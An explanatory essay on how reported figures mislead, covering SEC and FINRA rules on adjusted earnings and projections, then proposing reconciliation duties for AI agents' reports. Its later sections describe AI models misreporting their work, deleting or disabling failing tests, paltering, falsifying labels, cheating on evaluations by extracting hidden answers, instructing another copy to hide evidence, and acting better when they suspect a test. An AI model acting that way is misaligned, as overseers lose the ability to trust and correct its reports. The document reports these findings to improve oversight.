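FINRA first proposed an exception in 2023, for institutions and certain wealthy investors. SEC staff approved it on July 19, 2024, but the SEC suspended the approval a week later, and the exception never took effect. On February 10, 2026, FINRA proposed a version that is not limited to those groups. Brokers would still have to believe that recipients had the expertise and resources to understand the risks, so they could not send projections to a mass retail audience.

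The proposed conditions resemble those of the Marketing Rule and explicitly require brokers to have a reasonable basis for their assumptions and keep written records of that basis. An assumption that three weeks of cryptocurrency gains will continue for a year would be hard to defend under that test. The exception would not cover backtests or model portfolios. Excluding them makes sense if the concern is selection, because a broker can try thousands of backtests before showing one. But a broker can also be selective with projections, by choosing the most optimistic of several reasonable assumptions.

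In May 2026 the SEC began formal proceedings to decide whether to approve the proposal (FINRA, 2026). FINRA then amended the proposal. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Amends Its Proposal to Allow Projected Performance in Communications* (2026), one change would require firms to keep records showing the source of every projection or target return. The SEC invited comments on the amended version until July 28, 2026.

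## How the rules are checked and enforced

Any reader of an earnings release can see whether adjusted earnings come before the net loss and can check the arithmetic in the reconciliation. But only someone with access to the company's records can tell whether a restructuring charge includes ordinary salaries. An adviser's presentation to a dozen wealthy investors is even harder to check, because outsiders may never see it. The SEC therefore checks companies and advisers differently.

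### How a comment letter works

SEC staff check companies mainly by reading what they publish. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the SEC to review every public company's filings at least once every three years. *SEC Comment Letters on Firms' Use of Non-GAAP Measures* (Jo and Yang, 2020) describes the process. A company usually announces its quarterly earnings first and files the full report later, and the staff may comment on either. If they find a problem, they send the company their comments in a letter. The company answers in writing, and the exchange continues until the staff reply that they have no further comments. The SEC publishes the correspondence no sooner than 20 days after the review ends, and until then investors don't know that the staff have questioned the figures.

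A company announces earnings twelve times in three years, so a misleading measure could appear in many releases before the staff object to it. At a conference on December 9, 2025, Sarah Lowe, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said that once the staff object to a measure or adjustment, the company should generally remove it from its next filing and all later disclosures, including any figures for earlier periods. If the staff objected to the software company's restructuring add-back, for example, the company would have to take it out of last year's adjusted earnings as well as this year's. *SEC Officials* (Ho, 2025) reports that the staff may allow more time if they object only days before an earnings release. Lowe also encouraged companies to phone the reviewers if they don't understand why a measure is misleading.

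A comment letter carries no fine. ADT was unusual in having to pay a penalty over prominence.

### Who receives letters, and what changes

Between 2004 and July 2016, about 10% of the 47,133 reviews that produced a letter raised non-GAAP measures. The proportion was 63% when the letter covered both an earnings release or similar announcement and a quarterly or annual report. Jo and Yang read 573 letters about earnings releases and sorted the comments by subject:

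| Subject of the comment | Letters |
|---|---|
| Full non-GAAP income statement | 312 |
| Doubtful exclusions | 188 |
| Other problems of prominence | 125 |
| No clear reason why the measure is useful | 81 |
| Missing or inappropriate reconciliation | 74 |
| General comments | 61 |

One letter could raise several subjects. More than half included an objection to the full adjusted income statement. In the study by Gomez and colleagues, removing this format made analysts' forecasts worse.

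To find out what attracts these comments, Jo and Yang compared 604 earnings releases that received them with 674 that did not, from companies of similar size and mostly in the same industry. Reporting a GAAP loss made a comment about 11 percentage points more likely, and displaying adjusted earnings prominently made it about 8 points more likely. Including a full adjusted income statement made it 51 points more likely, and once they accounted for that, the other two effects were no longer statistically significant. Almost half the releases in the sample had received a comment, so these percentages overstate the effect on an ordinary company's chances.

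Companies that excluded larger amounts were no more likely to receive a comment. The same was true of companies whose adjustments turned a loss into a profit or a fall in earnings into a rise, although these adjustments change a reader's impression most.

The letters had a similar effect on companies' next earnings releases. In those releases, 11% of recipients stopped publishing any non-GAAP measure, compared with 6% of other companies. Controlling for other differences narrowed the gap to about 2 percentage points. Recipients that kept their measures wrote more about them, moved adjusted earnings further from the headline and dropped their full adjusted income statements. But the amount they excluded did not change significantly, even when the staff had questioned their exclusions. Correspondence about exclusions was also particularly hard to conclude.

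Some companies may have persuaded the staff that their exclusions were reasonable. Another explanation is that the staff can settle a dispute about layout by looking at the release, but depend on what the company tells them in a dispute about costs. Recipients might also have replaced recurring exclusions with one-time ones of the same size, which the study would not have detected. The study also didn't check whether the two groups were already changing differently before the letters arrived. Its sample ends only two months after the stricter guidance of May 2016, so it provides little evidence about the letters that followed.

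### What auditors and internal controls cover

Auditors can see more than the SEC's reviewers because they inspect contracts, invoices and payroll records. But their opinion covers the financial statements, and Item 10(e) bars non-GAAP measures from those statements and the notes. The software company's auditor therefore gives an opinion on the $20 million loss but not on the $50 million of adjusted earnings. US auditing standards also require the auditor to read the rest of the annual report for material conflicts with the financial statements. This reading is much less thorough than an audit and doesn't cover the earnings release.

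The audit still makes the reconciliation more reliable. The GAAP loss at the top is audited, and the $45 million of stock pay and $20 million of amortization come from the same accounting records. But no auditor gives an opinion on the decision to leave those costs out. A category that exists only in the adjusted figures, like DXC's merger-related costs, gets even less scrutiny.

Quarterly figures receive a lighter check called a review. The auditor questions management and looks for figures that seem out of line, but does little testing of the underlying records.

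Companies must also maintain two overlapping sets of internal controls. Internal control over financial reporting consists of the procedures that keep the GAAP accounts reliable, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. At larger companies, an outside auditor must report on whether these controls work. Disclosure controls are broader and are meant to ensure that the people who decide what to publish receive the information the company must report. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify their conclusions about the disclosure controls.

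Checks on adjusted earnings rely mostly on a company's own disclosure controls. DXC's controls were weak because each department thought another had checked the excluded costs. A good control would have required a written reason for each exclusion and given one department the final decision. But managers who want a higher adjusted figure also design the controls, and no outside auditor has to report on whether the controls work.

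### Examining advisers

Investment advisers don't file their advertisements with the SEC, so its examiners have to ask for them. Rule 204-2 requires advisers to keep copies, and the law firm Goodwin (2023) advises them to save earlier versions of web pages too. Without those copies, an adviser could advertise a return for three months and then delete it, and examiners would have no record to check.

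In September 2022, two months before advisers had to comply with the Marketing Rule, the SEC's examiners announced a sweep, a check of many firms for the same problems. Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Penalizes Nine Advisers for Marketing Rule Violations in Ongoing Sweep* lists the sweep's subjects as policies, evidence for claims, record-keeping and performance advertising. The examiners referred several firms to the SEC's enforcement staff.

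On September 11, 2023, a few weeks after the Titan case, the SEC announced settlements with nine advisers that had advertised hypothetical performance to the public on their websites without the policies the Marketing Rule requires. Berger, Osnato and colleagues (2023) report penalties of $50,000 to $175,000 per firm, for a total of $850,000. Two of the nine had also failed to keep required copies of their advertising, according to EisnerAmper's *SEC Charges Nine Firms with Marketing Rule Violations* (2023).

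These cases were relatively easy to prove because the simulated returns were on public websites and the SEC could check whether each adviser had a suitable policy. It didn't have to show that a return was wrong or that any investor had relied on it. This kind of sweep can cover many firms with limited resources, but it is less likely to catch an adviser that has the right policy and uses it to approve misleading simulations. The SEC announced further groups of Marketing Rule settlements in April and September 2024.

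The examiners also publish risk alerts, which describe common problems without naming the firms. According to Vedder's *SEC Staff's Latest Marketing Rule Risk Alert*, the latest alert, dated December 16, 2025, covers testimonials, endorsements and third-party ratings, such as lists of top advisers, so it doesn't help an adviser decide how to calculate a net return or which periods to show.

*SEC Examinations Continues to Spotlight the Marketing Rule*, by the law firm Stradley Ronon, suggests that the alert may signal a milder approach, in which examiners deal with technical breaches themselves and leave enforcement for more serious cases. An adviser that omitted its five-year return might then have to correct the advertisement without paying a penalty. That seems proportionate for an honest mistake. But examiners' letters to advisers are generally confidential, unlike comment letters to companies,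 so other advisers would learn less from the correction.

### Bringing adjusted figures into the audit

Companies in many other countries use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) instead of GAAP. For years beginning on or after January 1, 2027, a new standard, IFRS 18, requires them to explain certain adjusted figures in the notes to their financial statements, which is almost the opposite of Item 10(e)'s approach. CPDbox's *What are management-defined performance measures, the new requirement in IFRS 18?* points out that this note is subject to audit if the company's accounts are.

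The requirement applies to management-defined performance measures. IFRS Foundation's *IFRIC Update June 2026* (2026) quotes the definition: a subtotal of income and expenses that a company uses in public communications to convey management's view of an aspect of the whole company's performance. The definition excludes subtotals that the standard lists or that IFRS already requires. The note must describe the measure clearly and show how it compares with the measures that IFRS defines. CPDbox's example note also explains the tax on each adjustment separately. A note like this would let the software company's readers reverse its stock-pay adjustment exactly, which they could not do because the company put all the tax on one line.

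The definition leaves out several measures that Regulation G covers:

| Figure | IFRS 18 | Regulation G |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted profit in a press release | Covered | Covered |
| Adjusted profit mentioned only in speeches or social media posts | Not covered | Covered |
| Free cash flow | Not covered | Covered |
| Number of customers | Not covered | Not covered |
| Adjusted profit in a confidential presentation to a few investors | Not covered, under a tentative decision | Not covered |

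The standard's guidance expressly excludes posts, speeches and written transcripts of speeches, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Management-defined Performance Measures* (2026). Free cash flow falls outside the standard because it isn't a subtotal of income and expenses. The board that writes the standards has tentatively decided to extend the requirement to cash flow measures, but it was still working on that project in October 2026. The standard usually excludes the profit of a single division because that figure doesn't describe the whole company. It does apply to private companies that use IFRS, whereas Regulation G generally applies only to companies that report to the SEC.

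IFRS 18 doesn't restrict how a company calculates its measure. Suppose the software company, reporting under IFRS, adds $8 million for sales it thinks it lost during an outage. In June 2026, the committee that interprets the standards tentatively concluded that a measure can still qualify if it includes hypothetical income like this, which the company will never record. The company would have to explain the $8 million in its notes. The auditor would check whether the measure faithfully represented management's view of performance, but would not have to decide whether it was a good measure. SEC staff, by contrast, could object to the $8 million as misleading.

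An audited note would probably have been more useful in a case like DXC's. An auditor checking whether the excluded costs matched the company's description would have had good reason to ask for the project breakdown that the assistant controller never received. An audit is less useful against aggressive but accurately described adjustments, which the standard permits. Audits also cost money, and CPDbox advises companies to reconsider which measures they publish. Some may drop useful ones to save on fees. Most companies have not yet applied IFRS 18, so it is too early to know whether managers exclude less when an auditor checks the note.

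### The proposal for half-yearly reports

On May 5, 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to let any domestic company that reports to it file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of three quarterly ones. According to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), a company would choose by checking a box on its annual report and could not change that choice until the next year. The half-yearly report would follow GAAP, and an auditor would review it. A company that chose half-yearly reporting would still have one set of audited accounts a year, but only one reviewed report rather than three.

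Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* notes that companies could keep announcing their first- and third-quarter results. Regulation G would still require them to compare adjusted earnings with a GAAP figure, but that figure would be less reliable. Suppose the software company announces adjusted earnings of $12 million and a GAAP loss of $5 million for January to March. Today, its quarterly report has to include the loss, and an auditor has to review it first. Under the proposal, the next reviewed figures would come in August and cover six months. If the company had wrongly moved $3 million of costs from March to April, the first-quarter loss should have been $8 million, but the six-month total would still be right.

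A company could also announce its results after good quarters and say nothing after bad ones. For now, some rules from outside the SEC discourage this. Nasdaq requires its listed companies to distribute quarterly financial information, and the S&P 500 index also has quarterly reporting rules. The SEC's proposal doesn't change these rules, but the stock exchanges may relax theirs to match it.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, argues that companies and their investors should decide how often to report. His *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* lists costs, management time and investors' expectations among the factors a company might consider. Supporters also say quarterly reports encourage short-term decisions and discourage companies from going public, according to *SEC proposes allowing public companies to opt out of quarterly earnings reports*, by McGee,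 Gillison and Sen. The number of exchange-listed companies in the United States has fallen from about 7,800 in 1997 to about 4,700 today, though reporting costs are only one possible cause.

CFi.CN's *SEC主席力挺半年报可选方案 称可减轻企业披露负担* (2026) describes Atkins's best example, a biotechnology company that has no revenue and may wait years for approval of its first drug. Investors learn little from its quarterly loss about whether the drug will work, and preparing the report uses money the company could spend on research. But the proposal extends well beyond such companies. Limiting the half-yearly option to companies with little or no revenue would still save this company money, without reducing the information available about large businesses.

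Opponents reply that investors would wait longer for bad news, while insiders would know about it and might trade on it. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and CFA Institute, which represent or certify investment professionals, warned of wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and clients. Part of what companies save would therefore become a cost to people trying to value them. *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back* (Persson, 2026) adds that giving companies more options could make reporting less standardized. An investor comparing two competitors might have first-quarter figures for only one.

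The SEC received about 200,000 comments on its proposal to make quarterly reporting optional. *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), from the campaign group Keep It Quarterly, cites an Ohio State University tracker that found 99% opposed. An organized campaign can produce many similar letters, so the total is better evidence of strong feeling than of whether the proposal is wrong. Atkins, the SEC chairman, responds that companies could still choose to report quarterly. That is true, but investors would lose the quarterly reports of any company that stopped.

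The plan was still a proposal in late November 2026. At that time, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that four business school professors thought the proposal overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

### Other changes under way

Another proposal, from May 19, 2026, would reduce the number of companies whose auditors must report on internal control over financial reporting. Companies would generally be exempt unless their publicly held shares were worth at least $2 billion and they had reported to the SEC for five years. The current threshold is $75 million for companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. The SEC estimates that about 81% of companies would be exempt, including many that already are. These companies account for only about 6.5% of the total value of publicly held shares,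 according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. The proposal would therefore spare many small companies the expense while keeping the requirement for the companies that make up most of the market's value. But investors in those small companies would have less assurance about their GAAP figures, which are also the starting point for their adjusted figures. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by early November, according to Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026).

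SEC staff are also reviewing Regulation S-K, apparently line by line, to limit required disclosures to information material to investors. Item 10(e) is part of that regulation, so the review could affect the prominence duty and the ban on certain adjustments. Regulation G is a separate rule, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the SEC to have rules on reconciliation and misleading figures, so those duties are harder to remove.

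At the December 2025 conference, the staff showed no sign of relaxing their view of adjusted figures. Companies had argued for keeping a potentially misleading measure because managers use it internally or investors expect to see it. Lowe said neither reason is generally enough by itself. The staff planned no new interpretations that year.

A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) expects the SEC to finalize some of its proposed rules in early 2027. It also warns that a new administration could reverse them, so a company that dismantles its quarterly reporting process to save money might later have to rebuild it.

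## How AI systems report on their own work

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in many steps. It might read files, run commands, search the web and edit code for an hour, then write a short final message about what it did. The full record also contains every command and its result, and often the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out as it works. Reading the full record can take nearly as long as doing the task. As people give agents longer tasks, they rely more on the final message.

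Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a billing program that has 40 automatic tests. The agent gets 34 of them to pass and deletes the other six. It could report this in three ways:

| Final message | What it is |
|---|---|
| "All 40 tests pass." | False |
| "All the tests now pass." | Accurate but misleading |
| "34 of the 40 tests pass. I deleted the other six because I couldn't fix the faults they found." | Accurate and complete |

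An overseer who reruns the tests will find that the first message is false, because only 34 tests are left. The second message would pass that check, much as the Trump Hotels earnings figure would have passed a recalculation.

Most measurements so far concern false reports like the first one. Developers and evaluators have also gotten very different scores from the same model in well-documented cases, but there people report the scores, not the model. A company that advertises its model's best score may have a model that reports its own work honestly, and the reverse is also possible.

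### Misleading customers with true statements

Paltering means misleading someone with true statements. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured it in language models in *Machine Bullshit*. One of their examples, which could have come from a fund advertisement, is "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns," with no mention of the high risks.

Their main experiment used 1,200 scenarios in a simulated shop. An AI assistant could see some or all of each product's features, while the customer could see only the price. The researchers compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training that rewards answers people rate highly. In this experiment, the training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

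After the training, the assistant, Llama-3-8b, made many more false claims. When a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed the product had it in 67.9% of cases, up from 11.8%. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it made the same claim in 84.5% of cases, up from 20.9%.

Paltering increased too, by 57.8%. To estimate the harm, the researchers related each customer's benefit from the purchase to four features of the assistant's answer:

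benefit = a + b₁ × (empty rhetoric) + b₂ × (vague wording) + b₃ × (paltering) + b₄ × (unverified claims)

Each feature counts as 1 if the answer contains it and 0 if it doesn't, so a coefficient of –0.5 means that the feature is associated with a benefit half a unit lower. Before the training, paltering (–0.49) and unverified claims (–0.58) did about equal harm. After the training, the coefficient for paltering was –0.89, while the coefficient for unverified claims had barely changed, at –0.53.

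The training could have confused the model about the products, or it could have made the model care less about describing them correctly. To find out which, the researchers compared what the model claimed with the probability it gave, when asked separately, that the claim was true:

index = 1 – |correlation between probability and claim|

An index near 1 means the model's claims are only weakly related to what it takes to be true. The index rose by 0.285 after the training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth but not much more confused about it.

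The paltering results depend on labels from another AI model. Those labels matched the majority view of human readers 70% to 90% of the time, but the readers hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Even people who had been asked to look for misleading answers often disagreed about which ones were misleading, and an overseer skimming a summary will probably be no better at identifying them.

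The experiment tested small models describing products, rather than agents describing their own work. In a separate test, the closest to an agent's position, assistants had to serve both a user and an institution with conflicting interests, and paltering by GPT-4o-mini rose by 9.7%. An agent whose training rewarded finished tasks might have a similar conflict when it reports an unfinished one, but the study did not test this.

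### Reports of completed work

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document describing the model and its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests of how honestly the model reports its work. One measures how often the model's final messages on coding tasks misrepresent what happened, for example by falsely claiming that it completed an action, checked a result or is still working in the background. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as Astra.

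In the other test, the model gets a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. OpenAI counts how often the model's final message doesn't mention the broken tool. GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra.

The search test comes closest to measuring selective reports. If a model answers from memory, every sentence may be correct, but a reader who expected a search will assume the model did one. However, the count also includes answers that invent search results, so it mixes omissions with false claims.

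The ratios show improvement but not how common the problem is. A fourfold fall could be from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.1%. Even the rates would be a poor guide to ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately chose coding tasks likely to elicit dishonesty. It also ran both tests without the standard instructions its products include to prevent such behavior.

To test models more realistically, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its employees and had each model write a new final turn in a simulated workspace. Another AI model looked for misbehavior and graded its severity from 0 to 4. Overclaiming success usually counts as low severity, while level 3 includes actions such as deleting data without permission.

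| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 3 or higher | 0.135% of tasks | 0.063% | –53% |
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% | –30% |

The card's opening summary accurately reports that Astra received roughly half as many higher-severity flags. The other figures appear later in the card, and the second row is more relevant to an overseer worried about exaggerated reports. The flags in that row cover many kinds of behavior, however, so 13.62% is not the rate of overclaiming. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the improvement would look larger than it is, but the gap in higher-severity flags remained when OpenAI excluded those tasks.

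Outside evaluators have found false reports too. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task that involved labeling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or held back a correction. Apollo warned that the low rate is not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Apollo had only three days for testing and the model often showed awareness of being evaluated.

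Other developers' models have had the same problem. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that 4.6% of code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It compares some other results with Claude Opus 4.8 instead, so these two percentages don't show how much of the improvement came before the newest model.

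There is less evidence of deliberate omission. A blog post, *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), describes a case from Anthropic's tests in which the model left something out and appeared to recognize the omission as deception. One case shows that a model can do this, but not how often. None of these studies measured how often agents describe finished work in sentences that are all true but mislead the overseer.

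A reader could in principle find what a summary omits by checking the full record. But OpenAI's card reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. Having another AI model read the record is therefore useful, but it can't fully replace an honest summary.

### One model, three time horizons

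Developers and outside evaluators also summarize a model's work, usually as a test score. The nonprofit research group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. Length means how long the task would take a human, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). If a model completes most one-hour tasks, half of ten-hour tasks and few longer ones, its time horizon is about ten hours.

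GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks. In one, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It had to decide how to count these attempts, and it published all three results:

| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
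| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

A model's success rate can depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes the four tasks where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

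METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, since the model did not do the task as set. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so this method can underestimate its ability. Excluding cheating attempts avoids judging them, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures what the model can get past the test, which is a poor guide to what it could do for an employer.

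The 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures also depend on how much cheating METR detected, because any cheat it missed counts as a success in both. Only five of the test's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, which no test of that kind could establish. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

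METR, the presenter here, is an outside evaluator but not a fully independent one. It had received confidential information, so OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it understood this review as a check for confidential material, and that the review did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

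METR had evidence, from its own observations and from incidents that OpenAI disclosed, that GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work. The model sometimes concealed misbehavior, and it had tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. Neither the time horizons, which are evidence about scoring, nor the model's cheating during the tests shows this kind of misreporting.

### One set of games, two kinds of test software

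ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the test measures whether the player succeeds and how few actions this takes. A model needs a harness, software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize tested each harness at six settings for how much the model reasons:

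| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

These twelve scores for one model, Astra, are all accurate, and they range from 17.5% to 99.9%. Changing the harness affects the score much more than changing the reasoning effort. Astra scores higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

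OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure. OpenAI had already argued for its preferred setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where it called GPT-5.6 Sol's low official scores puzzling for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. The argument is reasonable if customers will use the model with the same features, because a test that switches off its memory would then underestimate what they get. But someone choosing between companies needs every model tested under the same conditions, and ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the like-for-like comparison.

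TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, and that TNW itself had published it. The two scores came from different harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, or eight times as much. The mixed comparison makes Astra's score almost 13 times as high. If OpenAI's two settings also tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, it would have scored about 23% under conditions closer to those for the 99.9%, and Astra's score would be only about four times as high.

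Comparing Astra with humans also involves choosing a baseline. ARC Prize reports that Astra, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. It is a good measure of how efficiently successful players solve a level, but not of how a typical person would do.

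### Publishing the best score

OpenAI also chose the most favorable result more generally. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) points to a disclaimer in the launch post that scores "are the maximum at any effort". This makes little difference in the Provider Adapter results, because the six scores average 98.3%, but in the Standard harness the maximum is 62.7% and the average is 44.7%.

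Some of that gap is real, since a model can do better when it reasons for longer and customers can choose that setting. But scores also vary by chance, so the highest of several tends to reflect some luck. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that Astra's system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Without that information, readers can't tell how much of the gap is due to luck.

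A developer can also test many models and publish only the best, much as a fund company can start several funds in private and open only the winners to the public. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The site rates each model from these votes, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent.

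"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions privately shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March of that year. Academic laboratories tested none, which suggests that only certain developers knew about the option.

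To see how much private testing could raise a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, a gap wide enough to fit four models from other companies or laboratories on the leaderboard. The 17-point difference was due to chance and fell within each score's margin of error of about 21 points. If 27 identical copies had the same margin, treated as a 95% interval, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

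Private versions usually differ, so choosing the best-scoring one can also find a better model. Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap may reflect both quality and luck, and one test can't show how much comes from each. Publishing the best version's score is a problem only if readers take it for an unselected result or if the company then sells a different version. The site did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one available to customers.

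Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they showed that Meta had the opportunity to benefit, but not how much it benefited. Their simulation doesn't establish the amount either, because one passage of the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten versions and another puts it at about 50 points for twenty. Several of the researchers, including the lead ones, also worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had complained to the site about its own treatment. That is a reason to check their interpretation, but the identical-copy test is simple enough for another developer to repeat.

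## Applying these rules to AI reports

Each rule for companies and funds limits one of the presenter's four choices, and an overseer could limit an agent's choices in the same way:

| Rule for companies or funds | Matching duty for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Show the GAAP figure | Report a baseline number that the overseer defined before the work began |
| Reconcile the adjusted figure with it | List every step from the baseline to any other figure in the report |
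| Give the GAAP figure equal prominence | Put the baseline first, in the same place and style |
| Deduct fees | Report results without human help or extra attempts |
| Show one, five and ten years | Report a fixed set of runs, such as one run of the finished code or the latest 10, 50 and 200 tasks |
| Don't mislead | Don't leave out anything that would change the overseer's decision |

Human help and extra attempts resemble fees because they use the overseer's staff time or computing budget. Like fees, they can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent finishes 90 of 100 tasks, 30 of them with a person's help, and another finishes 75, five of them with help. The first agent finished 60 tasks without help, and the second finished 70.

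### A worked example

Suppose an agent repairs a program and reports that 96% of the tests pass, or 48 of 50. The program came with 60 tests, and the agent disabled ten of them. Six of the 48 passing tests failed at first and passed only when the agent ran them again. Two more passed only after a person edited the code.

The overseer's baseline is the share of all 60 original tests that pass on one run of the finished code, without human edits. That is 40 of 60, or 67%. The reconciliation looks like this:

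| | Tests passed | Tests counted | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 60 | 66.7% |
| Add: passed on a rerun | +6 | | 76.7% |
| Add: passed after a human edit | +2 | | 80.0% |
| Remove: tests the agent disabled | | –10 | 96.0% |
| **Agent's figure** | **48** | **50** | **96.0%** |

More than half of the 29-point difference comes from the disabled tests, although disabling them repaired nothing.

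The order of the steps affects how large each one looks. If the agent removed the disabled tests first, that step would add 13 points instead of 16, and the reruns would add 12 instead of 10. A company's reconciliation doesn't have this problem, because dollar adjustments are the same size in any order. A template for pass rates should therefore fix the order and show both counts and percentages.

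With equal prominence, the agent's message would begin:

> **40 of 60 tests pass on one run without help (67%). 48 of the 50 tests still enabled pass after reruns and human edits (96%).**

Some of the adjustments may be reasonable. If the overseer had asked the agent to remove a feature and the ten disabled tests checked only that feature, 50 would be the right number of tests to count. The six reruns may have been needed because of a slow network connection. An overseer who accepts the reruns but not the other adjustments can read 77% from the table.

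Reruns can also produce passes by luck. A test that passes at random half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three runs. An agent that reruns only failed tests will report a better result without improving the code, so it should also report how many reruns it made.

The reconciliation doesn't show anything that affects both figures equally. Suppose the agent also rewrote three of the 40 tests so that they pass whatever the program does. Those three count as passes in both the 67% and the 96%, so, like the restaurant gain at Trump Hotels, they don't appear in the table. The overseer can catch this by running a saved copy of the original tests. If the program fails all three, the baseline falls to 37 of 60, or 62%. But the saved copy wouldn't expose code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers, so the overseer still needs the general ban for tricks like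 that.

### Reporting standards for test scores

A proposed standard for developers already includes several of these duties. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, then set out 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting a model's results on tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A reviewer marks each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied.

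For full credit, a developer that used only part of a test has to give the number of questions in the original and explain how it chose the subset. A similar duty would have revealed the ten disabled tests. The developer also has to state how many times it ran the test, how uncertain the score is, and whether it generated several answers and kept the best. One of the standard's invented examples comes close to a reconciliation:

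| Test conditions | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, average of five runs | 47.3% | 42.1–52.5% |
| With extra scaffolding (software that helps the model work through the task) | 52.6% | 47.9–57.3% |
| With extra scaffolding, more computing resources and the best of five | 63.7% | 58.9–68.5% |

The last step adds 11.1 points but changes two things at once, so a reader can't tell how much comes from keeping the best of five. A proper reconciliation would show the two changes separately. The scaffolding step adds 5.3 points, but the two confidence intervals overlap, so part or all of that gain could be chance. A reconciliation of test scores therefore needs margins of error as well as the size of each gain.

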